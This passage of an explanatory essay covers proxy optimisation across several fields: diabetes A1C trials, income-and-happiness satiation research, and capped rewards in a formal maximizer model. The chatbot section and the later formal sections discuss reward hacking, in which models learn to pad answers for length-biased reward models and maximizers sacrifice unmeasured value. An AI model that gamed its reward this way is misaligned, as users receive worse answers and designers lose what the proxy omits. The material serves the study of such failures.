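An analysis of the trial's data suggests that the excess deaths came from the treatment used to lower A1C rather than from low A1C itself. In *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010) found that the risk of death in the intensive group rose by 66% for each additional percentage point of average A1C. Intensive therapy looked more dangerous than standard therapy only for people whose A1C stayed above 7%. If low A1C had been killing people, the excess deaths should have been among those who reached it. But people whose blood sugar stays high despite heavy treatment may be sicker in ways the analysis didn't capture, and Riddle and colleagues urged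 caution because they designed the analysis after the fact.

ADVANCE, another large trial, also brought A1C down to 6.4%. According to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, its intensive group had 7% fewer deaths than its standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. Severe hypoglycemia affected 2.7% of ADVANCE's intensive group and 16.2% of ACCORD's. These results suggest that 6.4% isn't dangerous in itself, although the ADVANCE patients started at 7.2%, so they needed a smaller reduction.

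Hypoglycemia is therefore an obvious possible cause. The recent review *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* calls it the likely cause of the ACCORD deaths. But Boyko's editorial *ACCORD Glycemia Results Continue to Puzzle* (2010) pointed out that only 5.9% of deaths in the intensive group and 5.1% in the standard group could be attributed to it. That is about 15 and 10 deaths, so hypoglycemia would explain roughly 5 of the 54 extra deaths. The true number could be higher if hypoglycemia triggered fatal heart problems that doctors did not trace to it.

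J-DOIT3, a more recent Japanese trial, recorded only 11 episodes of severe hypoglycemia among about 2,500 participants over a median of 8.5 years. Noda, Ueki and colleagues (2026), in *Search for the glycated hemoglobin target minimizing mortality*, found no clear level in this trial below which a lower A1C stopped being associated with fewer deaths. People who averaged below 6.5% had about 72% lower risk of death than people at 8.5% or above. This would be expected if hypoglycemia, or the drugs that cause it, had done the harm in earlier trials. However, Noda and colleagues did not subdivide the group below 6.5%, and only 18% of the intensive group reached the target of below 6.2%. They warn that their results don't show that very low levels are safe.

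Evidence for a bliss point in A1C itself comes mostly from observational studies. *Haemoglobin A1c Time‐In‐Range and Mortality in Adults With Diabetes* cites several that found a U-shaped relationship, with more deaths at both low and high A1C. A U-shape could also arise if illness or heavy drug treatment lowers A1C in people who are already likely to die. A reanalysis of ACCORD, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, reports the opposite of the trial's original result after adjusting for patients who switched treatments. Because patients don't switch at random, the adjustment loses some of the protection against bias that randomization provides.

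The methods used to lower A1C seem more likely to have caused the harm than the low A1C itself, at least down to about 6.4%. ACCORD provides little evidence about levels below 6%, since average A1C was that low at only 4.4% of the intensive group's visits.

The American Diabetes Association's standards for 2025, in *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), recommend an A1C below 7% for many adults, and the 2026 edition keeps that general target. Lower levels "may be acceptable and even beneficial" if patients can reach them safely. Doctors can aim for up to about 8% when a patient has a short life expectancy or the harms of treatment outweigh the benefits. The association's warning about near-normal targets applies to people with long-standing type 2 diabetes who take drugs with a high risk of hypoglycemia. Newer drugs carry less of this risk.

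The standards also explain why the best A1C target can be above the level at which lowering it stops helping. Going from 7% to 6% reduces damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, but the absolute benefit is much smaller than the benefit of going from a very high level to a moderate one. If the side effects of treatment don't shrink in the same way, further lowering eventually isn't worth it, even for a patient whom a lower A1C itself would not harm.

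### How long a chatbot's answer should be

Chatbot developers face a similar problem with the length of answers. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which one people will choose. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is the proxy, and it may give longer answers higher scores.

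People often choose the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how this imbalance in the training data lets reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality, which makes the chatbot's answers worse when users want something short and accurate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives a more favorable explanation, that people like detail, which takes more words, and typically rate a thorough answer with evidence above a brief, vague one. If so, a good reward model shouldn't ignore length completely.

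In an earlier experiment, described in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained a chatbot with a reward based only on length, equal to the number of words divided by 100. They judged the answers with a stronger reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. Its scores rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept rising. A previous study had found that rewarding length worked well, but it had stopped at 400 steps, before the decline would have shown up.

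Much of the harm seems to have come from how the chatbot made its answers longer. When Kim and Seo multiplied the length reward by a penalty for repetition, the later decline was much smaller. When they also multiplied it by a measure of relevance to the question, the stronger model's scores rose reliably. This resembles the ACCORD dispute in that the means of increasing x did more damage than x itself. But the judge was also a reward model, and may itself have favored long answers.

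The best length also depends on the question. Kim and Seo contrast "How can I make a good first impression?", which has many good answers, with "How many movies are in the Fast and Furious franchise?", which has one. Their best reward gave credit for length only on open-ended questions.

Newer reward models can err in the other direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, none built on a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer, which averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not it is padded. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually picked it when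 it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The test compares only two lengths of correct answer, so it shows the direction of each model's bias but not the length it scores highest.

Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates padded from concise answers, and removing it. This did not reduce accuracy on concise answers.

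Other corrections have done worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two of them, one that balances answer lengths in the training data and one that scores length separately from quality. Both weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward models less accurate overall. On questions where annotators preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. These corrections treat length as if it related to quality in the same way for every question, which is like using one bliss point for the two people whose bliss points differ.

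Replacing the reward model with a checklist doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), who studied training that grades answers against written criteria. They found that criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and that longer answers met more of them. Criteria requiring something to be absent showed no such link with length. Such a checklist rewards each thing an answer includes and rarely penalizes including too much, so answers grow longer during training.

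## Whether people stop gaining from more income and other measured goods

Under the formula in the 100-unit example, people gain nothing from x beyond 40 units. Real people may never reach such a point with the things that proxies measure. Researchers have studied this most closely for income, and for years they disagreed about whether it has a satiation point.

The best-known case that people stop gaining from more income comes from Kahneman and Deaton (2010), *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*. They analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup telephone survey of US residents. To measure *life evaluation*, the survey asked people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). To measure *emotional well-being*, it asked yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether they had felt happiness,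 worry or stress for a lot of the day.

People's ratings of their lives on the ladder scale kept rising with income. People in households earning $90,000 to $120,000 a year scored 0.23 higher than people earning $60,000 to $90,000, and people above $120,000 scored another 0.23 higher. Daily feelings also improved with income, but the two highest groups hardly differed. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that daily feelings stop improving somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000, a range whose midpoint is the often-quoted $75,000.

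These results suggest that true utility has a plateau in income if it is how people feel from day to day, but not if it is how they judge their lives as a whole. Kahneman and Deaton left open which would be the better guide for policy. They also warned that they had compared different people, not the same people before and after a raise. Someone whose pay rises from $100,000 to $150,000 may well be delighted, although the pleasure is likely to fade.

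### Gains that shrink without ending

Kahneman and Deaton plotted well-being against the logarithm of income, as most later researchers have done, because people tend to notice proportional changes. A $100 raise means more to someone on the minimum wage than to a financial executive, but doubling each person's income might mean about the same to both.

If well-being rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, each doubling of income adds the same amount. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 helps as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000, so an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much at $200,000 as at $20,000. The gain from an extra dollar keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and total well-being has no upper limit.

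This curve looks flat at high incomes when income is plotted on an ordinary dollar scale. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, attributed many claims of satiation to a cursory look at such graphs. Various scholars had claimed that national income stops mattering above $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000 per person. Stevenson and Wolfers tested this on Gallup World Poll data from 155 countries by fitting a line whose slope could change at $15,000. Ladder scores rose by 0.67 standard deviations per unit of log income above that point and by 0.25 below it. They also compared individuals within each of 98 countries, and in 61 of them the line was steeper for household incomes above $15,000.

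They also used a 2007 poll of 1,014 Americans that recorded unusually high incomes. The share who called themselves very happy was 35% among people with incomes below $10,000, 60% between $75,000 and $100,000, and 83% between $250,000 and $500,000. It was 100% above $500,000, but that group had only eight people.

If the value of x rises logarithmically, enough x can make up for the loss of y. Suppose people in the 100-unit example value x at 10 ln x. They start with 65.7 points, could have 67.9 with about 39 units of x, and fall to 46.1 when the maximizer turns everything into x. But if the maximizer got nine units of x from each unit of y, they would end up slightly better off than they started. With a plateau at 40, no amount of x could do that.

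The evidence can't show that gains continue forever. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* reports that the benefit of a proportional increase in income is largest at an income of about $665 a year, then shrinks but stays positive. A curve like this flattens faster than a logarithm and might be a case of smooth saturation.

### Satiation points with few people above them

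Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, used Gallup World Poll data on 1,709,734 people and found a global satiation point for life evaluation at $95,000 a year. According to Gallup's summary, Ray's *Being Too Rich Can Hurt Your Chances at Happiness*, positive emotions stopped improving at $60,000 and negative ones at $75,000.

Jebb and colleagues divided each household's income by the square root of its size, so their $95,000 satiation point corresponds to $190,000 for a family of four. A family of three with an income of $120,000 has an adjusted income of only about $69,000. Many people in the income range where Kahneman and Deaton found ladder scores still rising may therefore have been below the satiation point.

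Stevenson and Wolfers could also have missed a plateau that starts this high. When comparing countries, they tested for bends only up to $25,000 per person, and their curves for the 25 most populous countries left out the richest tenth of each population.

But few people are above the points that Jebb and colleagues found. Only 12,800 respondents in the analysis (1.05%) had incomes above $95,000. In Australia and New Zealand, where the point was $125,000, 267 people were above it.

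The estimates also depend on how flexible a curve the researchers fitted. They built curves from segments that meet at points called knots, and used fewer knots when a curve seemed to follow noise. For negative feelings in Western Europe and Scandinavia, the estimated satiation point was $95,000 with six knots and $50,000 with four.

Average life evaluation was lower above $95,000 (7.40) than at the satiation point (7.58). If income caused this difference, the satiation point would be a bliss point. But the difference is weak evidence that more money makes anyone's life worse, because so few people had incomes that high and there was no experiment.

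### When the survey scale runs out

A yes-or-no question can make happiness appear to level off when it is still rising. Suppose someone's usual happiness is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a higher income raises it to 80. They would say yes in both cases if asked whether they felt happy for a lot of yesterday. The survey detects an increase only when someone's answer changes from no to yes, and few people can make that change once nearly everyone says yes.

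Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, argued that earlier studies could have found a plateau because many people's responses were already at the top of the scale. In the two studies that had found a plateau, over 70% of responses from even the poorest people were at the highest possible level of positive feeling. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed US adults at random moments through their phones to report how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Only 5.5% of their 1,725,994 responses were at the top of the scale.

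Average feelings rose with the logarithm of income at practically the same rate above $80,000 (a slope of 0.110) as below it (0.109). The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample, but their life satisfaction also rose in a straight line with log income, as it does in representative samples. This makes it less likely that the way they were recruited produced the result.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compares average happiness across incomes. It also compares the least happy people at one income with the least happy at another, and does the same for people at other levels of happiness. It puts the bend at $100,000, roughly the old threshold after inflation. The slopes below give the rise in happiness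 per unit of log income.

| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

For the least happy 15%, the slope of happiness against income was not statistically different from zero above $100,000. For people in the middle, the slope was nearly the same above $100,000 as below it. At the 85th percentile of happiness, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, whereas a ceiling in the scale would have made it rise more slowly.

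So Kahneman and Deaton had found a real plateau, but only among unhappy people. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the Gallup questions to a dementia test that most healthy elderly people pass with full marks. Such a test measures how severe someone's dementia is but can't distinguish between healthy people. Similarly, the Gallup questions measured degrees of unhappiness. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that raising income to about $100,000 can relieve many miseries, but that more money can't relieve those that remain, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

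An average can therefore rise steadily while some people have stopped gaining. If true utility adds up everyone's happiness, the total hides the plateau among unhappy people. The plateau matters more if true utility gives extra weight to suffering, as it would under some policy goals that Kahneman and Deaton discuss.

The differences in happiness between income levels are small. Median happiness at a household income of $250,000 was only about five points higher than at $15,000 on a 100-point scale. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a roughly fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

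*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* finds hardly any relation between income and daily feelings at any level of income, and *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* lists several similar findings from American and German surveys. Better measurement may explain part of the disagreement. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, used several graded questions about emotions instead of yes-or-no ones. It found that people felt better in richer countries, and that feelings within a country improved as its GDP per person grew.

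### The very rich

Most surveys include few people with incomes above a few hundred thousand dollars. In 2024, Killingsworth combined his own data with earlier surveys of millionaires around the world and of people on the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* reports that average life satisfaction on a 7-point scale was just above 4 for people with low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest groups. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners. The comparison combines separate studies and has no data on the wealthy groups' moment-to-moment feelings.

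In two samples of more than 4,000 millionaires, *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, found that richer millionaires were happier than others only above $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other, and the differences were modest. A flat stretch can therefore be followed by another rise, so it doesn't prove that people have reached a satiation point.

### Why income is a weak test

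People can spend income on almost anything, so when they have enough of one good, they spend the next dollar on another. Suppose every good costs $1 a unit and nobody wants more than 40 units of any of them. Having enough of the most important good is worth 40 points, enough of the second is worth 20, and enough of the nth is worth 40/n. People buy the most important goods first.

In this example, a person with $400 has enough of ten goods and 117 points. With $800 they have enough of twenty goods and 144 points, and with $1,600 they have enough of forty goods and 171 points. Each doubling of income adds about 27 points, so points rise nearly logarithmically with income even though every good has a satiation point. The example follows Alfred Marshall's law of satiable wants. A maximizer rewarded for supplying only the most important good would still reach that good's satiation point at 40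 units.

Calories have a bliss point, since most adults use roughly 2,000 to 3,000 a day and someone who regularly eats much more gains weight. Someone with ten times the income buys better food, not ten times as many calories, and spends a smaller share of their income on food, which economists call Engel's law. Well-being could keep rising with spending on food long after it had started to fall with calories.

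Most proxies measure something more like calories than income. A step count, a blood sugar reading and the number of words in a chatbot's answer each track one thing, which people can't trade for something else once they have enough. So the lack of a clear satiation point in income is little reason to doubt that these have one. Researchers have to test whether each one does, as they tried to do for blood sugar in the ACCORD trial.

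Income is also a poor test because earning it takes time and effort. Ideally, researchers would measure how well-being changes with x while y stays fixed. But people with higher incomes often work longer hours and have more responsibility, so the surveys measure the benefit of the money minus the burden of earning it.

In Killingsworth's 2021 study, higher earners were more likely to feel short of time, and happiness rose more steeply with income when he held this constant. His later study of more than 1.8 million reports, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *More money makes people happier but not at work*, found that happiness rose steadily with income outside work but not during it. UNSW BusinessThink's *More money makes people happier, but not at work* explains that better-paid jobs may bring more autonomy and prestige but also more stress, and that these roughly cancel out. Jebb and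 colleagues offered a similar explanation for the fall in life evaluations at high incomes. The harm may come from heavier workloads rather than from the money, which would make it a loss of y rather than a bliss point in x.

### Keynes and needs that depend on other people

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that a century later the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people might share the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks. He distinguished *absolute* needs, which people feel whatever others have, from *relative* needs, which people feel only if meeting those needs makes them superior to others. He thought that absolute needs could soon be satisfied but that relative needs might be insatiable, because they grow as the general standard rises.

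Keynes meant that people whose absolute needs are satisfied would prefer to devote their energies to "non-economic purposes", not that they would gain nothing from more. In the 100-unit example, with x worth 10 ln x, people reach this point at about 39 units of x. Past it, another unit of x is still useful, but less useful than the y they would give up for it. A logarithmic relation between income and well-being therefore doesn't refute him, since people can have enough in his sense without reaching a satiation point.

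Relative needs can remove the protection that satiation offers. Suppose two people each divide 100 units between x and y, and each has the usual true utility, min(x, 40) + 4√y, plus one point for every unit of x they have more than the other, or minus one for every unit less. If both choose 40 units of x, each has 71 points. If one of them goes to 96 units, that person has 104 points and the other falls to 15. The other's best reply is also 96 units, which leaves them with 48 points each. Both have maximized their own true utility, not a mistaken proxy, but each has wasted 56 units on x.

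It is uncertain how much well-being depends on relative income. *Income and Well-Being* found that both absolute and relative income reduced negative emotion, but only relative income increased positive emotion. However, Stevenson and Wolfers found that people in richer countries are happier on average, at least by how they evaluate their lives. This would not be so if only relative income mattered and people compared themselves only with others in their own country.

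Proxies based on rank, such as a school's position in a league table, create a similar contest even when the people being served have only absolute needs. Pupils may stop benefiting from more test practice after a certain amount, but a school that stops there falls behind schools that continue. If every school adds an hour of practice, the order may stay the same while every pupil loses an hour of something else.

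Attention is different because all the competitors can gain at once for a while. A viewer may have had enough entertainment after an hour, but every further minute still benefits the company that gets it, whether it comes from a rival or from the viewer's sleep. Total viewing can therefore grow well past the point where viewers have had enough, up to the length of the day.

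## What a maximizer does once a capped reward is full

A maximizer continues past the point where people have had enough because its proxy keeps rising. A designer who knows roughly how much is enough could write that limit into the proxy. In the 100-unit example, the designer would replace the proxy x with min(x, 40). The new proxy has a *hard cap*, meaning that it rises with each of the first 40 units of x and then stays constant. Assume the maximizer is certain how much x there is, so it knows when it has reached the cap.

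Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, that maximizing a proxy pushes every omitted attribute to its lower bound, no longer applies when the reward is capped. Its proof assumes a final state with some y left and shows that turning a little of that y into x would raise the score, which contradicts the state being final. At x = 40 and y = 60, one more unit of x leaves the score at 40, so there is no contradiction and this can be the final state.

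Below the cap, the proof works as before. A maximizer with fewer than 40 units of x can always raise its score by taking more, no matter how much y it gives up. If the budget were 30 units, it would turn all 30 into x. The cap helps only if the maximizer can fill it and have resources left over. Here it has 60 units of *slack*, resources that it has no reason to turn into x.

The maximizer has no reason to leave the remaining 60 units as y either. Every feasible state with at least 40 units of x gets the top score, so these states form a *tie*, a set of outcomes that the proxy scores as equally best. The tie includes (40, 60), which has the highest possible true utility, 71.0. It also includes (100, 0), where an uncapped maximizer ends up, and (40, 0), where 60 units are wasted, both of which have a true utility of 40.

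In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot only has to approach the highest possible proxy score. Once it gets there, it could move forever between states with that same score, turning y into x and back again.

### How good is a tie?

If the maximizer picks uniformly at random from all the tied states, true utility averages about 56.5, barely above the starting 55.8, and about 45% of the tied states are worse than the start. If people instead have a bliss point and value x at 2x − x²/40, true utility is 65.8 at the start but averages 41.5 across the tied states, because many of them have x far past the bliss point.

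Neth notes that a proxy can have several maximizers and suggests judging it by the worst of them, or attaching probabilities to the paths a maximizer might take, but he develops neither idea. If the maximizer ends in the worst tied state, the gap between the best state and the final one is 31 points, the same as without a cap. If it chooses among the tied states at random with equal probability, the gap averages 14.5 points, and with the luckiest choice it is zero.

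Cross and colleagues use a more lenient test, calling a proxy catastrophic only if optimizing it ends badly whatever the method. They prove that a proxy can be catastrophic only if every state it ranks highest is bad. The proxy min(x, 40) is not catastrophic under this definition because (40, 60), a good state, is among its top states, although the maximizer may still end up at (100, 0).

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses the term *simplification* for turning strict preferences into ties. A cap simplifies the proxy x because it drops some of x's rankings and reverses none. But min(x, 40) does not simplify true utility, because it still ranks (40, 0) above (39, 61), which is worth 70.2 points to people. Designers also can't always choose which outcomes tie. In one of the paper's examples, which has four possible policies, any reward that gives three of them the same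 value gives the fourth that value too.

### Effort and least change

A small penalty for acting is enough to settle the tie well. Suppose the maximizer loses 0.001 points for every unit it moves. Starting from (20, 80), it gains 20 points by turning 20 units of y into x and loses 0.02 to the penalty. Any further move would only lose points, so it stops at (40, 60). Any penalty above zero and below one point per unit gives the same result.

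The result depends on what the penalty applies to. If the maximizer is penalized for each unit of x it holds, it will stop at 40 units of x, but it can still destroy y without penalty, so every amount of y from 0 to 60 gives it the same score. True utility over these states averages 60.7. If the penalty is instead on change and the world starts at (70, 30), the cap is already full, so the maximizer leaves everything where it is, including 30 units of x that nobody needs.

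Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's definition of an efficient robot also favors small changes. They call a feasible state *efficiently reachable* if no other feasible state scores at least as high on the proxy while being at least as close to the start in every attribute and closer in at least one. With the proxy x, (100, 0) is efficiently reachable because no other feasible state scores as high. With the proxy min(x, 40), the only efficiently reachable full state is (40, 60), because every other full state has more x or less y and is therefore further from the start at (20, 80).

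An efficient robot makes the least change needed to fill the cap, so it preserves what is there but doesn't look for improvements. If some resources start out unused, it fills the cap from them and leaves the rest of them idle, even when they could have gone into y. A stricter rule can also block useful changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's impact-minimizing robot, which may not change y, can't add any x when it starts at (20, 80). The cap also doesn't make a robot efficient, so efficiency is a separate assumption.

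### Side aims, intended or not

The walker with three free hours takes about a hundred steps a minute. If his counter stopped at 6,000 steps, he would reach the cap in one hour and have two hours left. He might go home to his family or sit on a bench. If he enjoys walking even slightly more than being at home, he will walk for all three hours, just as he would without the cap.

Researchers who try to infer an agent's goals from its behavior have to assume something about how it chooses between equally good actions. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is natural to assume that an optimal agent takes all its optimal actions with equal probability. An alternative is to assume only that it breaks ties in some fixed but unspecified way.

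*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024) first makes the more convenient assumption that an indifferent agent does whatever is best for the person it works for, then shows how to remove that assumption. If one of the tied policies is strictly the best for that person, an arbitrarily small bonus can make it the agent's only optimal policy. The proof covers tasks in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

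In the 100-unit example, the bonus could be 0.001 points per unit of y. Adding it to min(x, 40) makes (40, 60) the only best state, but adding it to the uncapped proxy x doesn't change the best state, because a unit of x still scores a thousand times as much as a unit of y. With the cap in place, the designer only needs to know that y is good, not how much it is worth compared with x.

Even so, someone has to be able to measure y, and many designers leave an attribute out because they can't. The bonus is also a proxy, which the maximizer uses to allocate the remaining 60 units. Suppose people value two omitted attributes, y and z, at 4√y + 4√z. The best division has 40 units of x and 30 each of y and z, for 83.8 points. If the bonus rewards only y, the maximizer puts all 60 units into y and none into z, for 71.0 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem holds again for those 60 units,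 but the loss is much smaller than with an uncapped proxy, which would have left people with 40 points.

Once the capped reward is full, an unintended side aim can decide what the maximizer does just as a designed bonus can. If a small error makes the proxy min(x, 40) + 0.000001x, the maximizer goes to (100, 0). *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning agents, which learn to maximize a reward. Suppose an agent has two equally good actions and always takes the first. Xu raises the long-run value of the second by an arbitrarily small amount ε, then derives a reward function that produces the new values. This reward differs from the old one by less than 2ε at every point, but it makes the second action the only best one, so the agent switches to it completely.

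An agent that chooses evenly at random among m tied actions is still sensitive to tiny changes in the reward. Xu shows that such a change can shift a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability onto one of the actions. Counted in whole units, the 100-unit example has 1,891 tied states, so almost all of the probability could move.

Xu also proves that a tiny change in the reward can suddenly shrink the set of best actions but can't suddenly add actions that were far from the best. A slightly wrong capped reward will therefore still get people about 40 units of x, though the error determines what happens to the rest.

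Xu focuses mainly on language models, where many different answers can earn the same reward. He argues that a small penalty for long answers or a small bonus for correct formatting can determine which of them the model gives. He also shows that adding a reward for randomness in the agent's choices makes its behavior change gradually as the original reward changes, but makes it sometimes choose worse actions.

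### An arbitrary rule

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a highly capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a proxy reward over outcomes. The proxy may score some outcomes equally. To settle ties, they put every possible outcome in a fixed numbered list, and the agent picks whichever tied outcome comes first. (Strictly, the list contains probability distributions over outcomes, because the agent's actions may have uncertain results.)

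One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is how much true reward an agent gets if it chooses its behavior knowing nothing about the environment or the true reward. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that moves its joints at random, falls over and stays there. The second is how much true reward an agent gets if it skillfully pursues an unrelated reward. This is usually much worse, because the agent rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V between the two.

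Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × [V log(V/v) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − v))].

Here v is slightly above the lower baseline, and p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over possible environments. The expression in square brackets grows as V and v move apart. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the proxy must contain about 2.3 million bits.

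The theorem doesn't require the proxy to keep increasing in any variable, so it covers capped proxies. In this model, capping can't fix a proxy that contains too little information about the true reward, because a cap only removes distinctions the proxy used to make.

The proof depends on how the agent breaks ties. If the cap is so low that every outcome gets the same score, an agent that follows Marklund and colleagues' tie-breaking rule still uses all its skill to bring about the first achievable outcome on the list. This amounts to pursuing an unrelated reward, and it leads to catastrophe.

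Suppose instead that an indifferent agent followed the first *policy* on a list, whatever that led to. It would act without regard to its environment, like the robot that falls over. If all such uninformed policies are about equally good, which Marklund and colleagues think will often be so, the result is at or above the threshold. The same proxy is therefore catastrophic or harmless depending on whether the agent keeps steering towards outcomes when it has nothing to gain.

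Some training methods favor the harmless kind of tie-breaking. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often keep a language model close to its pretrained version while training it with rewards. In their formula for such an agent, the probability of each policy is proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its score. Policies that fill the cap have equal scores, so the agent chooses among them as it would have before training. Marklund and colleagues also prove that maximizing a proxy weakly enough can do better than the uninformed baseline, even if the proxy contains very little information, provided that some of the uninformed policies are better than others.

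The main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. A second version allows groups of outcomes that share a reward. Neither version fits the 100-unit example, where neighboring outcomes have similar but unequal rewards, such as 71.0 for (40, 60) and 70.7 for (41, 59).

### A reward that never quite fills

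A reward that saturates smoothly, such as 1 − e^(−x/10), approaches its upper limit but never reaches it. This one is at 0.98 when x = 40. Because it is strictly increasing, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies in full, and the maximizer goes to (100, 0). The last 60 units of x raise its reward by less than 0.02 and lower people's utility by 31 points.

A small penalty on each unit of x makes the maximizer stop earlier. At x units, one more unit adds about 0.1 × e^(−x/10) to the score, so the maximizer stops when that gain falls to the penalty. With a penalty of 0.001 per unit, it stops at about 46 units. The table compares this reward with a hard cap on the same scale, min(x, 40)/40, assuming that whatever the maximizer doesn't take remains as y.

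| Price per unit of x | x with smooth saturation | True utility | x with a hard cap | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.0 | 58.1 | 40 | 71.0 |
| 0.001 | 46.1 | 69.4 | 40 | 71.0 |
| 0.0001 | 69.1 | 62.2 | 40 | 71.0 |
| 0.00001 | 92.1 | 51.2 | 40 | 71.0 |
| None | 100 | 40.0 | Anything from 40 to 100 | 40.0 to 71.0 |

With smooth saturation, the maximizer chooses 23 more units of x for each tenfold cut in the penalty per unit of x, so the designer has to get the penalty roughly right. With a hard cap, any positive penalty up to 0.025 gives the same result. If there is no penalty, smooth saturation is certain to lead to the worst outcome, while a hard cap leaves the maximizer indifferent among all values of x that reach the cap.

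Rounding can give a smooth reward a hard cap at a point that nobody chose. If a computer stores the smooth score to three decimal places, every state with more than about 76 units of x scores 1.000.

### Where to put the cap

A designer may not know that people have had enough at exactly 40 units, so the table below shows the results of other caps for two maximizers. One makes the smallest change that fills the cap, and the other chooses evenly at random among the tied states.

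| Cap | True utility, smallest change | True utility, random tied state |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| 30 | 63.5 | 56.5 |
| 40 | 71.0 | 56.5 |
| 50 | 68.3 | 55.1 |
| 60 | 65.3 | 53.5 |
| 80 | 57.9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

If the maximizer makes the smallest change, any cap between 20 and 84 leaves people better off than at the start. Setting the cap 20 units too high loses 5.7 points, while setting it 20 units too low loses 15.2. The loss is larger when the cap is too low because each unit of x below 40 is worth a full point, and the y it replaces is worth only about a quarter of a point.

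That asymmetry depends on y being plentiful. If there were only 45 units to divide, a cap of 45 would lower true utility by 8.9 points compared with a cap of 40, while a cap of 35 would lower it by only 1.3. If the maximizer chooses at random, the cap's placement hardly matters, because no cap raises average true utility more than about one point above its starting value.

The best cap on x is the amount beyond which the resources would do more good elsewhere, which isn't always the satiation point. If people value x at 10 ln x, they always gain from having more, but a cap of 39 still gives them the best possible result, 67.9 points, compared with 46.1 without a cap. If they value x at 2x − x²/40, their bliss point is 40, but the best cap is about 35.

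### A cap on a sum

Many proxies add up several things. Suppose a proxy rewards food and medicine, and people have enough with 20 units of each. Each unit up to that amount is worth one point to them, and y is worth 4√y points, as before. They start with 15 units of food, 5 of medicine and 80 of y, which is worth 55.8 points.

A designer could cap the total, so that the score is min(food + medicine, 40). The maximizer then needs 20 more units of either kind to reach the cap. If it adds 5 units of food and 15 of medicine, true utility rises to 71.0. If it adds only food, true utility is 56.0, because 15 of the 20 new units are surplus. Efficient reachability doesn't settle this tie, since both options take 20 units from y and neither is closer to the start in every attribute. If there is also a small penalty on effort, and medicine takes slightly more effort to produce, the maximizer will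 add only food.

Capping each part separately, with min(food, 20) + min(medicine, 20), fixes this problem. The score is highest only when people have at least 20 units of both, and a maximizer that makes the smallest change ends at 71.0.

But separate caps are dangerous when one of them is hard to fill. Suppose each further unit of medicine uses up 5 units of y. To fill both caps, the maximizer uses all 80 units of y, 5 for the missing food and 75 for the missing medicine, and true utility falls to 40. With a cap on the total instead, the maximizer would add 20 units of food and stop with true utility at 56.0, not far below the best possible 59.6.

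## Why a capped goal can still use up everything

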